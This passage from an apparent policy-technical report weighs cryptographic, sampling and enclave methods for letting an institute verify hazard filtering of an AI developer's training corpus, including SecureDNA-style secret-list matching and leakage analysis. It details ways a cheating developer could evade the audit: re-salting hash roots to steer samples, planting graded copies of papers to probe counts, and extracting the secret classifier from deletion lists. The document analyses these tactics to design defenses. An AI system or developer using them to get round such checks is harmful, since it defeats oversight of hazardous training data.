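Liang and colleagues report more recent proving times for language models. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters took 41 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove one sequence of 512 tokens. A document of 1,000 tokens needs two sequences, so the corpus would take 82 billion seconds, or about 2,600 machine-years. At the three dollars per GPU-hour assumed earlier, those nearly 23 million GPU-hours would cost $68 million. Their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, took 15.7 seconds per sequence, or about 1,000 machine-years for the corpus. The example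 classifier lies between the two.

These figures are optimistic. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the times instead of timing a complete proof about real text. They report the time for commitments separately. Committing to the weights took another 171 seconds. A prover does this once per model, but has to commit to the intermediate values again for every audit. They also had the GPU to themselves, and in other tests they saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared it. Their test text is public, while a proof for a hazard filter would have to keep the text secret and tie it to the corpus's hash tree.

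Other measurements suggest that 2,600 machine-years is more like a lower limit than a typical figure, although the hardware and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, took 104 seconds for only 16 tokens on 32 processor threads. Longer texts take less time per token, and proving 32 tokens took only 1.8 times as long as proving 4. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, projects about 14 minutes for the same model if the layers run one after another.

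Computing on encrypted data takes even longer. *MOAI* (2026) runs BERT, a small text classifier, under homomorphic encryption. In batches of 256, each input of up to 128 tokens takes 9.6 minutes on an ordinary processor or 2.36 minutes on a GPU. For joint computation by several parties, *SecureRouter* (2026) cites over 60 seconds for BERT, compared with less than one second on unencrypted data. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) finds that most such tests stop at models of BERT's size. PUMA, a three-party system, was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters, and it took about 5 minutes to generate each token.

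| Method | Model | Time for one input | Inputs in the example corpus | Total machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liang and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters | 41 seconds, 512 tokens | 2 billion | 2,600 years |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liang and colleagues) | 125 million parameters | 15.7 seconds, 512 tokens | 2 billion | 1,000 years |
| Joint calculation (*SecureRouter*) | BERT | 60 seconds, at most 512 tokens | At least 2 billion | At least 3,800 years |
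| Homomorphic encryption (*MOAI*) | BERT | 2.36 minutes, 128 tokens | 8 billion | 36,000 years |

The enclave needs about 670 GPU-hours for the same job. At three dollars per GPU-hour, homomorphic encryption would cost nearly a billion dollars, not including the cost of proofs.

### Proving a sample

The two sides can reduce the computation by testing only a random sample of documents. If 1 in 10,000 documents in the corpus would be flagged, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 30,000 would be (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if none of the 30,000 is flagged, the institute can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 documents in the whole corpus would be. The size of the corpus does not matter. As a rule of thumb, if none of n sampled documents is flagged, the flagged rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

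In another audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used sampling to test whether a recommender was hiding a particular film. They estimated the film's rank to within 5 percent from 600 samples for $0.42, and to within 1 percent from 14,979 samples for $10.59. This fivefold gain in precision took about 25 times as many samples, but the same gain takes only five times as many when the sample contains no flagged documents.

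| Documents sampled, none flagged | Highest likely rate of flagged documents | Flagged documents that could remain in a billion | Cost at ZkAudit's 10 cents | Cost at 41 seconds per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | $300,000 | $205,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | $3 million | $2 million |
| All | None | 0 | $100 million | $68 million |

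A sample of 30,000 also makes the encrypted methods feasible. Based on the times above, two-party computation would take about 1,000 hours, which many machines could share, and homomorphic encryption would take about 9,400 GPU-hours, or $28,000. Proofs about encrypted calculations would still be too expensive, costing about $85 million for the sample if they slowed the work by the same factor of 3,000.

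The proof of each calculation can also cover only a sample of the model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests this method on models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters, though it ran the largest only once. If the proof covers 8 random layers of an 80-layer model, a prover who falsified a single layer would escape detection 90 percent of the time. However, the sample from an unfiltered example corpus would contain about 33 flagged documents, and the prover would have to falsify the score of every one. The chance of escaping detection on all 33 is about 3 percent.

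Sampling works best as a check on an enclave's removal run. It serves the same purpose as re-running a sample on other hardware, but the institute does not have to trust a second chip. If the developer broke the enclave and kept every document, the 33 flagged documents would reveal the breach.

As with a re-run, a developer that cheats more selectively is more likely to escape detection. A developer that broke the enclave would know which documents the classifier flagged, so it could delete the harmless ones and keep the 95,000 hazardous ones. A sample of 30,000 would then miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. If the developer kept only the 10,000 it most wanted, the sample would miss them three times in four. Those documents contain about 10 million tokens, and the sample doesn't measure how dangerous they are. It also doesn't cover documents that the developer never committed to.

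The developer must not influence which documents the sample includes. ZkAudit normally takes its random numbers from a public source, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version that derives them from the root of the hash tree. This version would let a developer change one salt, recompute the root and look at the new sample before publishing anything. With 95,000 hazardous documents in the corpus, the developer would need about 17 attempts on average to find a sample that contained none of them. The institute should therefore add its own random number after the developer has published the root. The sample should also consist of pieces of equal length. Otherwise, the developer could combine a thousand hazardous papers into one document and make them a thousand times less likely to appear.

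A checking run needs a much larger sample. In a sample of 30,000 documents, the classifier at its ordinary threshold would wrongly flag about 30 if the corpus were clean and flag about 33 if it were unfiltered, a difference too small to be useful. At the stricter threshold described earlier, it would flag an average of 0.3 documents in a clean corpus and 2.1 in an unfiltered one. An unfiltered corpus would then show no flags about one time in eight, and a clean one would show at least one about one time in four. With 3 million documents, the averages at the stricter threshold become 30 and 210, which are easy to tell apart, but the proofs would cost between $200,000 and $300,000.

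## Matching documents against a secret list

Most of the computation in the cryptographic methods goes into running a classifier. If the criteria are only a list of items, such as known documents, passages or technical terms, the two sides only need to find which items appear in the corpus. That takes far less computation, and a system called SecureDNA already screens orders for synthetic DNA in a similar way.

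### Screening DNA orders

Companies that synthesize DNA can make almost any sequence customers order, including parts of dangerous viruses. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how SecureDNA checks orders against a database of hazards. The orders may contain trade secrets, and the database also has to stay secret, for the same reasons as a hazard filter's criteria.

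The software splits each order into all overlapping windows of 30 or 42 DNA letters. It also translates the DNA into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and takes windows of 20. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of 30. The database holds windows from known pathogens and toxins, along with variants the researchers predict would work the same way. The software then judges whether an order is dangerous by checking whether any of its windows is in the database.

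The two sides could hash their windows and compare the hashes, but this would hide very little. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰ possible 30-letter windows, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. A thousand graphics processors, each computing ten billion hashes a second, could hash all of them in about 32 hours, and their owner could then decode both the orders and the database. Mixing a secret key into the hash does not help if both sides know the key. A third party has to hold the key and help compute the hashes without seeing the windows.

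The tool for this is an oblivious pseudorandom function. *RFC 9497*, a specification by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues from an internet research group, defines it as a protocol between a client with an input x and a server with a key k. The client obtains a scrambled value F(k, x) and learns nothing about k. The server's operator learns neither x nor F(k, x).

In SecureDNA, the scrambled value is M(x)ᵏ, where M is a public function that hashes a window x to an element of a mathematical group. The key k exists only as shares k₁ to kₙ on separate key servers. Any t of these servers can apply the key together, and the operators of fewer than t know nothing about it. The protocol has four steps:

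1. The DNA company picks a random number β and sends t of the key servers the blinded value X = M(x)^β.
2. Each server returns Yᵢ = X^(kᵢλᵢ), where λᵢ is a public number that depends only on which servers take part.
3. The company multiplies the answers, which gives M(x)^(βk), and raises the product to the power 1/β, which leaves M(x)ᵏ.
4. The company sends M(x)ᵏ to a database server, which stores M(d)ᵏ for every hazardous window d and looks for a match.

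The people who compile the list scramble their items through the same key servers, so the servers' operators do not see the list either. The database operator holds only scrambled values.

### A toy calculation

This example keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 3 then repeat every 11 steps, because 3¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1.

Suppose the key is 7 and server i holds the share 7 + i, so servers 1, 2 and 3 hold 8, 9 and 10. Any two shares determine the line 7 + i, and its value at i = 0 is the key. For servers 1 and 2, the key equals 2 × 8 − 9 = 7. Server 1 therefore uses the exponent 16, which is 5 modulo 11, and server 2 uses −9, which is 2 modulo 11.

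| Step | Formula | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| Company hashes the window | M(x) | 3 |
| Company blinds it with β = 4 | M(x)^β | 3⁴ = 81, remainder 12 |
| First server applies its share | X^(k₁λ₁) | 12⁵, remainder 18 |
| Second server applies its share | X^(k₂λ₂) | 12², remainder 6 |
| Company combines the answers | Y₁ × Y₂ | 18 × 6 = 108, remainder 16 |
| Company unblinds the result | (Y₁ × Y₂)^(1/β) | 16³, remainder 2 |

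Dividing by β in the exponent means raising to the power 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which wraps around to 1. The result is 2, which equals 3⁷, so the blinding has cancelled and only the effect of the key remains. If the company checks the same window again with β = 5, the result is still 2, but the servers receive 13 instead of 12, so their operators cannot tell that the two requests were about the same window.

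A faulty or dishonest key server could turn a match into a miss by returning a wrong number. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues, describes a check against this, which SecureDNA has adopted. In the toy version, the company knows from the initial setup that the right answer for 4 is 8. Along with its window, 3, it sends an extra value, 9, chosen because 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves 4. The right answers for 3 and 9 are 2 and 4, and their product is the expected 8. A wrong answer to either request would change the product. The server's operator cannot make two errors cancel, because each request has its own β. The check added less than 5 percent to the running time in every test. The verifiable version in *RFC 9497*, in which the server proves that it used the right key, requires more computation from the server.

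### The operational test

Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 real sequences from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The sequences contained 67 million DNA letters, 6 million of which encoded stored data instead of genes. The system let 0.91 percent of the sequences through with an alert and denied 0.41 percent, or roughly 600.

The researchers found no random false alarms. None of the data-storage sequences triggered an alert, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. This result depended on careful curation of the database. About 4 percent of the sequences matched something in the uncurated version. About two-thirds of those matched only windows that also occur in harmless genes, and the working database leaves those windows out.

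The developers ran this test themselves and decided what counted as a false alarm. Nearly two in five of the denied genes came from viruses that were only related to a listed one, and a customer working on such a virus might call the denial a false alarm. Real orders also contain few hazards, so the test gives little evidence of how many the system would miss.

After each check, the database server issues a signed, time-stamped record of how many windows it compared and which version of the list it used. The record resembles the certificate for a hazard filter, but it does not identify the order. A newer version of the software has an optional mode that also signs a hash of the query and the answer, which is closer to what an institute would need.

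### Guessing attacks and rate limits

Anyone who can query any item can slowly map the list, so the key servers limit how many windows a company can submit in 24 hours. The prototype could screen about ten billion letters a year, and trying every 30-letter window at that rate would take more than 100 million years. However, someone who already suspects that a particular virus is on the list can check with a single order.

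In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined how well these limits hold. They did not break the cryptography, and they judged the secrecy of the orders to be well protected, but they found a weakness in how the computers identify themselves to each other. A DNA company could be sure that it had reached a genuine server, but the server could not be sure which company was asking. An attacker who controlled one corrupted server could therefore pose as an honest company and use up its allowance of queries. The researchers built a working demonstration of this attack.

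The researchers considered the risk low, because the attacker would first have to corrupt a server or trick a company into connecting to a false one. Their fix makes each side sign a message that names both parties and the session. It took about five lines of code and is included in version 1.1.0 of the software. They also found that one machine generated the whole key, although the design called for the servers to generate it jointly. SecureDNA's team said it would change this. The team relies heavily on monitoring to catch abuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the monitoring software.

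The team also told the researchers that keeping the list secret was not very important, since most known hazards are already public. It mainly wants to hide a few newly discovered hazards and the particular variants in the database, which it replaces from time to time. Sherman and colleagues disagree, and point out that a much simpler design would work if the list did not need to be secret.

A customer with a large quantum computer could break the system by working out the key from one window and its scrambled value. SecureDNA's team doubted that a quantum-resistant version would be fast enough. *A Maliciously-Secure Post-Quantum OPRF from Crypto Dark Matter* (Aranha, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that also guards against cheating. An institute whose list must stay secret for decades has more reason than a DNA company to accept slower matching for this protection.

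### What changes with text

A hazard filter could use the same protocol, with passages or terms in place of DNA windows. The developer would scramble each item from its corpus, and the institute would compare the results with its scrambled list. The institute would not share that list, because a developer with a copy could privately test guesses about what is on it.

Rate limits work much less well for text than for DNA. There are vastly more possible DNA windows than honest customers submit, so a limit can allow all the honest traffic and still stop a search. With a term list, an attacker could probably find most of O'Brien and colleagues' 6,178 terms by trying ten million technical words and phrases. Checking a full corpus takes up to trillions of look-ups, so a limit high enough to allow that would also allow the attack. The institute should instead limit what it answers, for example by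 giving one total for each committed corpus and allowing few runs.

A developer can easily guess a textbook term on a secret list or test whether a published paper is on it, but would practically never guess 50 consecutive words of a classified report it had not seen. Exact matching therefore offers the strongest secrecy for documents that were never public, although a corpus gathered from the open web should contain few of them.

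The corpus also needs protection from guessing. If the institute held the whole key, it could scramble a novel or a news archive and look for matching values in what the developer had sent. SecureDNA avoids this by splitting the key across several servers, but the institute and the developer could instead hold one share each, with both shares needed to scramble an item. The institute would then need the developer's help to scramble each guess, and the developer could refuse to scramble more items than the agreed length of the list. The institute could likewise refuse requests beyond the agreed size of the corpus.

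Baum and colleagues assume that a company using SecureDNA wants to avoid making hazards, since a company that does not could skip the screening. This assumption does not carry over to training data, because a developer that wants to keep hazardous text could submit windows from a clean corpus instead. The blinded values look random, so the institute could not tell from them where the windows came from. It would need a zero-knowledge proof that the blinded values match the committed documents, at least for a random sample, or a re-run in a neutral place.

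### How many look-ups a corpus needs

To find exact copies of whole documents, the developer scrambles one hash per document, or a billion for the example corpus. This would miss a copy with one changed comma, so it is better to match passages. A document of 1,000 tokens contains 951 overlapping passages of 50 tokens, so the corpus needs 951 billion look-ups. For a term list with phrases of one to four tokens, each document has 1,000 + 999 + 998 + 997 = 3,994 phrases to look up, or about four trillion in all.

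In tests by Baum and colleagues, the cheat-resistant protocol processed 20,000 items in 1.405 seconds, with five key servers and one processor core per participant. The costs below assume five cents per core-hour, five cents per gigabyte sent, and 32 bytes per scrambled value.

| Items looked up | Total look-ups | Time on one set of servers | Computing cost | Network cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1 billion | 20 hours | $6 | $18 |
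| One passage in 50 | 19 billion | 15 days | $110 | $330 |
| Every 50-token passage | 951 billion | 2.1 years | $5,600 | $17,000 |
| Every phrase of one to four tokens | 4 trillion | 8.9 years | $23,000 | $70,000 |

A thousand sets of servers could check every passage in about 19 hours. For a term list, the developer could greatly reduce the work by scrambling each distinct phrase only once. These costs are tiny compared with the $68 million estimated earlier for proving the classifier's score on every document, but they exclude the cost of proving that the developer submitted the right text.

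To check one passage in 50, both sides could apply a public rule, such as keeping only passages whose ordinary hash is divisible by 50. They would then keep the same passages without consulting each other. A complete copy of a listed document would contain about 19 of the kept passages, so the check would almost never miss it. A copied extract of 100 tokens contains only 51 passages, and the rule has a 36 percent chance of keeping none of them.

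### What exact matching misses

Passage matching finds copied text but misses paraphrases, translations and new articles that explain the same method, all of which a language model can produce in seconds.

DNA screening has a milder form of this problem. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that AI design tools could rewrite known dangerous proteins with quite different sequences, and that some screening software did not reliably detect them. After the software's makers issued patches, the screening software caught on average 97 percent of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. A redesigned protein still has to function, which limits the possible changes and lets a screener predict some of them.

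Text can vary much more freely. If ten words in a sentence each have three acceptable versions, the sentence has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, variants. An institute could list all of these, but a paragraph of ten such sentences has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ variants, too many to list, even without reordering or translation. Hashes that tolerate small edits, like the one in Apple's 2021 proposal for matching photographs against a hidden list, would catch light editing but not a new explanation of the same material.

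Terms survive paraphrasing better than passages do, since a rewritten paper usually keeps its technical vocabulary. However, they also occur in harmless documents, so a term list raises false alarms more often than SecureDNA does. It works better as the first stage of a filter, as in O'Brien and colleagues' design. If their list selected 8.42 percent of the example corpus, as it did of their web text, the classifier would process 84 million documents instead of a billion. In an enclave, this would take about 56 GPU-hours instead of 670. Proving the scores cryptographically would still take about 220 machine-years and cost $5.7 million, so the classifier would account for most of the filter's cost even with the list as a first stage.

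## What the results reveal to each side

Enclaves and cryptographic protocols hide a computation's inputs and intermediate steps, but not its result. Duddu and colleagues describe joint computation as leaking nothing beyond its output, though a hazard filter's output can reveal a great deal. A removal run gives the developer an edited version of its whole corpus, and a detailed count can show the institute what kinds of text the corpus contains. Both leaks would occur even if the hardware and cryptography were flawless.

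### What the developer gets from a removal run

The developer can compare the two versions of the example corpus to get a list of the 1,094,900 deleted documents. About 95,000 of them are hazardous, or roughly one in twelve, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole corpus. The developer's staff could not read a billion documents to find the dangerous ones, but a language model could sort through the million or so deleted ones fairly cheaply.

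A more precise classifier makes this leak worse. At the stricter threshold suggested earlier for checking runs, the classifier would delete only about 70,000 documents. The developer would lose far less harmless text, but 60,000 of the documents on its list would be hazardous.

The list of deletions covers only documents the developer already had, but it also labels each of the developer's documents as dangerous if deleted and harmless if kept. The developer could use these labels to train a classifier that imitates the institute's, then run it on the open scientific literature.

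### Copying a classifier from its answers

Researchers call this kind of copying model extraction. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services revealed enough for outsiders to copy simple models efficiently. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites Anthropic's February 2026 statement that three rival laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. One removal run on the example corpus would produce about 60 times as many answers as there were exchanges, though each answer would only be "keep" or "delete".

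In the best-known experiment on text classifiers, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019, *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*) copied a classifier that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. They sent it 67,349 sentences from Wikipedia and trained their own model on the answers, at an estimated cost of $62. The copy agreed with the original on 94.9 percent of test sentences. Agreement was 94.2 percent when the original gave only verdicts without scores, so hiding the scores hardly helped. A copy trained on a tenth as many answers was 89.6 percent accurate, compared with 91.4 percent for the full copy and 93.1 percent for the original. Random strings of words worked nearly as well as real sentences.

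Starting from the same public language model as the original helped the attackers, and so did the easy task. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a copy trained on 392,702 answers agreed with the original only 82 percent of the time. A hazard classifier that draws fine distinctions between harmless and dangerous virology might also be hard to copy.

Gaikwad's newer experiments used much simpler classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a limit. One used 68 census features to predict whether someone's income exceeded a certain level. The table shows how often an attacker's copy disagreed with the original, depending on how the attacker chose its questions and what answers it received.

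| Answers received | Random questions | Questions chosen to be informative | Random questions, with the nearest opposite case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

In the last column, the attacker also received the closest example that the classifier would have labeled the opposite way. A filter would not deliberately supply such examples, but a developer could get similar ones by submitting many slightly different versions of one paper. If the classifier deletes one version and keeps another, the difference between them shows roughly where its cutoff is.

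These numbers do not show how hard it is to copy a hazard classifier. The survey *SoK* (2026) does not rank extraction methods across papers, because the papers differ in what the attacker knows and how it chooses its questions. Agreement rates can also mislead, since a copy that never flagged anything would agree with the institute's classifier on 99.89 percent of the example corpus. The developer could avoid this problem by training its copy on all its deletions and a similar number of kept documents, which would give it 16 times as many flagged examples as Krishna and colleagues had answers in total. A single removal run therefore probably gives a capable developer enough examples to build a useful imitation.

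Recovering the classifier's exact weights is much harder. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) did this for small image classifiers that had about 14,000 weights and returned only a label. The attack needed between 5 billion and 106 billion questions, which the researchers could choose freely and adapt as they went. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) found that some parts of a network become exponentially harder to recover as the network gets deeper, but it also found a way to reproduce the network's outputs without recovering those parts directly. The example classifier has 400 million weights, and text cannot be adjusted in tiny steps the way an image can, so its weights are probably safe. However, the developer does not need the weights to imitate the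 classifier's behavior.

### Counting the bits

The size of an output limits how much anyone can learn from it. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The number of flagged documents in the example corpus could be anything from zero to a billion, so a count carries at most log₂(1,000,000,001), or about 30 bits.

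The list of flagged documents carries far more. If K of N documents are flagged, the information in the list is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose K documents from N:

log₂ C(N, K) ≈ N × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)], where p = K/N

With N = 1 billion and K = 1,094,900, this comes to about 12 million bits, or about 11 per flagged document. A developer with a good filter of its own would learn less, because it could have predicted many of the flags.

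| Output of one run | Most it can carry | Most that 52 weekly runs can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 52 bits |
| Count | 30 bits | 1,600 bits |
| Counts for 20 equal sources | 510 bits | 27,000 bits |
| List of flagged documents | 12 million bits | 640 million bits |
| A 16-bit score for every document | 16 billion bits | 830 billion bits |

The yearly totals assume that the developer submits different documents each week, since repeating a run on the same files would produce the same answer. The list is about 500 times smaller than the example classifier, which takes up 6.4 billion bits. But the imitators in the experiments did not need to reproduce every weight, and Krishna and colleagues started from a public model that already contained most of what their copy needed.

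### Planted documents and repeated runs

A low number of bits limits how much the developer learns, but the developer can still choose which facts it learns. Suppose the developer wants to know which of five papers the classifier flags. It submits a corpus with one copy of the first paper, two of the second, four of the third, eight of the fourth and sixteen of the fifth, with small edits so that no two copies are identical. If the count of flagged documents is 13, which is 1 + 4 + 8, the classifier flagged the first, third and fourth papers. A corpus of 537 million documents could test 29 papers this way with a single count.

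A developer can learn whether the filter flags a specific paper even if each run returns only a pass or fail. If the limit is 20,000 flags, the developer can submit 20,001 versions of the paper and see whether the corpus fails. If it suspects that one of 1,000 papers is flagged, it can submit 20,001 versions of each paper in half the group, use the result to tell which half contains the flagged paper, and repeat with that half. It would find the paper in ten runs.

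If each run reported counts, 52 weekly runs could answer questions about 1,508 chosen documents. In Gaikwad's test, answers on 1,000 chosen inputs were enough to copy the census classifier with 0.6 percent error. The cryptographic design described earlier that keeps only a small final layer secret uses the same simple kind of classifier for that layer. Copying the layer would take more answers because it would have more features than the census example, but an institute that allowed weekly counts should not expect it to stay secret for many years.

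### What the institute learns about the corpus

The institute has good reason to ask for more than a total, because the checking runs showed that a small rise in the share of ordinary biology can make a clean corpus look worse than an unfiltered one. Counts for each source would help the institute interpret the result, but they would also show what the corpus is made of.

Suppose 720,000 of the flags come from web pages and 300,000 from journal articles. From tests on public text, the institute knows that its classifier flags about 0.08 percent of ordinary web pages and 3 percent of ordinary journal articles. It can divide the counts by these rates to estimate that the developer has 900 million web pages and 10 million articles. The developer might have spent years negotiating licences for those articles, and competitors would like to know how many it has.

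The institute can learn more by comparing runs. If the total rises by 300,000 between March and April, it can guess that the developer bought a scientific archive. Narrow questions are the most sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues note that asking whether a dataset contains a particular item could help identify copyright violations, and a developer facing lawsuits will not want to answer such questions through a hazard filter.

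The program could use the breakdown without releasing it by computing the expected number of false flags from the mix of sources, using that number to set the limit, and outputting only a pass or fail. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on the expected false-flag rate for each type of source. The institute would also have to trust the developer's source labels, unless the program classified the sources itself, because a developer could get a more generous limit by labelling ordinary web pages as journal articles.

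### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit what a published number reveals about any single item in a dataset. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be two corpora that differ in one document. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) is in S]

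A small ε means that adding or removing one document hardly changes the probability of any result. Someone who sees the result can therefore learn very little about whether that document was in the corpus.

For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of a value x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). Suppose ε is 0.1 and the true count is 1,094,900. The program draws −14 and publishes 1,094,886. If one flagged document had been missing, the true count would have been 1,094,899, and the published number would have been 1.105 times as likely. A person who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the document was in the corpus should lower that to 47.5 percent. No other published number could have changed the estimate by more, up or down.

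The noise hardly reduces the count's usefulness to the institute, because with this ε the reported count is within 30 of the true count 95 percent of the time. The noise also gives the institute's criteria the same protection, since changing how the classifier labels one document also changes the count by one. The program has to generate the noise from random numbers that neither side can predict, because a party that knew the noise could subtract it.

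However, this protection covers single documents, and the most important secrets in a hazard filter involve many. To hide whether the corpus contains a particular archive of 100,000 documents, the program would have to allow for the classifier flagging all of them. At the same ε, the noise would need to be 100,000 times larger, often in the millions, which would obscure a count of about a million. Noise also does little against planted documents. A developer that expected noise could start with 64 copies of the first paper instead of one and still get answers about 23 papers from one count, with a 96 percent chance that the noise would be too small to spoil them.

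Repeated runs also weaken privacy, because someone could average the published numbers until little noise remained. If each run has an ε of 0.1, then 52 runs on the same documents have a combined ε of up to 5.2, and the ratio between the probabilities can rise from 1.105 to about 180. The program should therefore derive the noise from a secret value and the root of the corpus, so that repeating a run on the same corpus gives the same noisy answer.

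Differential privacy does not work for a removal run, because the developer needs a separate decision about each document. To protect each decision with an ε of 1, the program would have to reverse it 27 percent of the time. The program would then delete about 270 million unflagged documents and leave more than a quarter of the flagged ones in the corpus.

### Smaller outputs, fewer runs and an earlier commitment

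An institute with sensitive criteria could rule out removal runs and release only aggregate results. This is the most effective simple remedy, since it cuts the output from millions of bits to 30 or fewer. But the developer would then need a good filter of its own, and the institute would have to accept the weaker evidence of a checking run.

The institute also needs to limit the number of runs, much as SecureDNA limits look-ups in its secret list. Twelve counts a year would reveal at most 360 bits of information. The limit should cover all developers together, because they all query the same classifier and might share what they learn. A limit helps much less for removal runs, since the first run alone produces over a million flagged examples.

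A limit on runs can hurt honest developers, who may need extra runs after a machine fails or after they add or remove a source. But if the institute allows free repeats, a developer could pretend a machine had failed. One compromise would be to allow a new run only when the previous certificate belongs to a corpus that the developer used for training. This would rule out a corpus of 20,001 versions of one paper, but the institute would need evidence about the training run, which is hard to get.

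The order of events also matters, because a developer that has to commit to its corpus before the institute fixes the classifier cannot design documents for that classifier or adapt its questions to earlier answers. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains why adapting is valuable, using a classifier with one hidden threshold. Finding the threshold with an error rate of ε (here not a privacy level) takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only about log₂(1/ε) if the learner can choose each example after seeing the last answer. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 random examples or 10 chosen ones.

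*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for simple classifiers. By these formulas, ignoring constants and smaller factors, copying a small final layer with 384 features would also take far fewer chosen answers than random ones, about 3,800 instead of 384,000. An early commitment would therefore make copying from counts about 100 times slower. It would not protect the classifier in a removal run, which supplies a billion answers at once.

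To keep this benefit, the institute would need a new classifier for each run, because a developer that had learned about the old one could plan its next corpus around it. Training and testing one each time is expensive. Outsiders could also no longer use a shared commitment to check that the institute had applied the same criteria to every developer. And because the new classifier would have to find the same hazards, much of what the developer learned from the old one would still apply.

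An institute should also be careful about marking borderline documents "for review". Gaikwad analyzed classifiers that sometimes decline to answer. Declining near the limit hinders someone who already knows the classifier and wants to get a document just past it, but it helps someone trying to learn the classifier, because each refusal shows that the limit is close. Declining at random gives no such clue, but it does little to stop a persistent learner, who needs only about 1.4 times as many questions when 30 percent are refused.

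### Extra random removals

If a removal run is unavoidable, the program could also delete harmless documents at random, so that the developer could not be sure why any particular document had disappeared. If it deleted an extra 1 percent of the example corpus, or about ten million documents, only one deletion in ten would come from the classifier. The random deletions would remove about 10 billion tokens, nine times as many as the classifier removes.

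Even with random deletions added, the list would still carry about 7 million bits about the classifier's verdicts, down from 12 million, by the same kind of calculation as before. The random deletions would look like ordinary web text, while the classifier's would cluster around a few subjects. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a similar defense, in which a service gives random wrong answers. It raised the cost of copying a simple classifier from 9 cents to $3.65, which is too little to deter anyone.

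Decoys from the same subjects as the hazards would be harder to recognize, but using them would remove the scientific documents that the developer most wants to keep. The program must not randomly leave some flagged documents in the corpus, because that would weaken the filter.

### Sealing the filtered corpus

The strongest remedy is to keep the filtered corpus from the developer. The program encrypts it with a key that only an enclave running the agreed training software can use. The developer receives the trained model and the certificate, but never learns which documents went into training. This would also tie the certificate to the training run, because the developer would never hold the filtered corpus and so could not swap it for another.

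The main practical drawback is that training has to run on protected hardware, with the slowdown described earlier. The training software also has to hide anything that would identify the deleted documents, including logs that show the text of a batch or how well the model predicted a particular document. Even from the number of training steps, someone could estimate roughly how much text the filter removed, unless the program pads the data.

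Sealing would not hide which subjects the criteria cover, because a filter that works leaves gaps in what the model knows. The developer could question the model about hundreds of topics and see where it did unusually badly. The developer could also compare the model's predictions on documents that the developer suspects were removed with its predictions on documents known to have been kept. This comparison would be weak evidence about a document that appears only once in a trillion tokens, but it could be quite informative about a whole subject.

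### What a developer loses by not looking

A sealed corpus also prevents the developer from inspecting its own training data to diagnose problems. When a training run goes wrong, engineers look at the text the model was training on at the time. When a filter behaves strangely, they read what it deleted, as the Anthropic researchers did in their study of pretraining filters. In a sealed run, a file-format error that deleted every document from one source could go unnoticed until the finished model performed badly.

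On average, the filter would remove harmless text amounting to about 0.1 percent of the example corpus, but the losses would not be spread evenly. If the corpus contained 10 million scientific papers and half of the classifier's mistakes fell on them, the developer would lose 5 percent of its papers without knowing which ones. The developer also could not distinguish mistakes from abuse, such as deliberately deleting everything from a particular publisher, and could not appeal specific deletions. If someone asked the developer to stop using their personal data, it could not say whether the filter had already removed that data.

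The institute could let the developer read a random sample of the deletions. With 1,000 documents, the developer could estimate the share that are harmless, 91 percent in this example, to within about two percentage points. But about 87 of the documents would be hazardous, and all 1,000 would be labelled examples of what the classifier flags. Repeated samples would soon bring the total close to the roughly 6,700 answers that Krishna and colleagues used to make a fairly good copy of a model.

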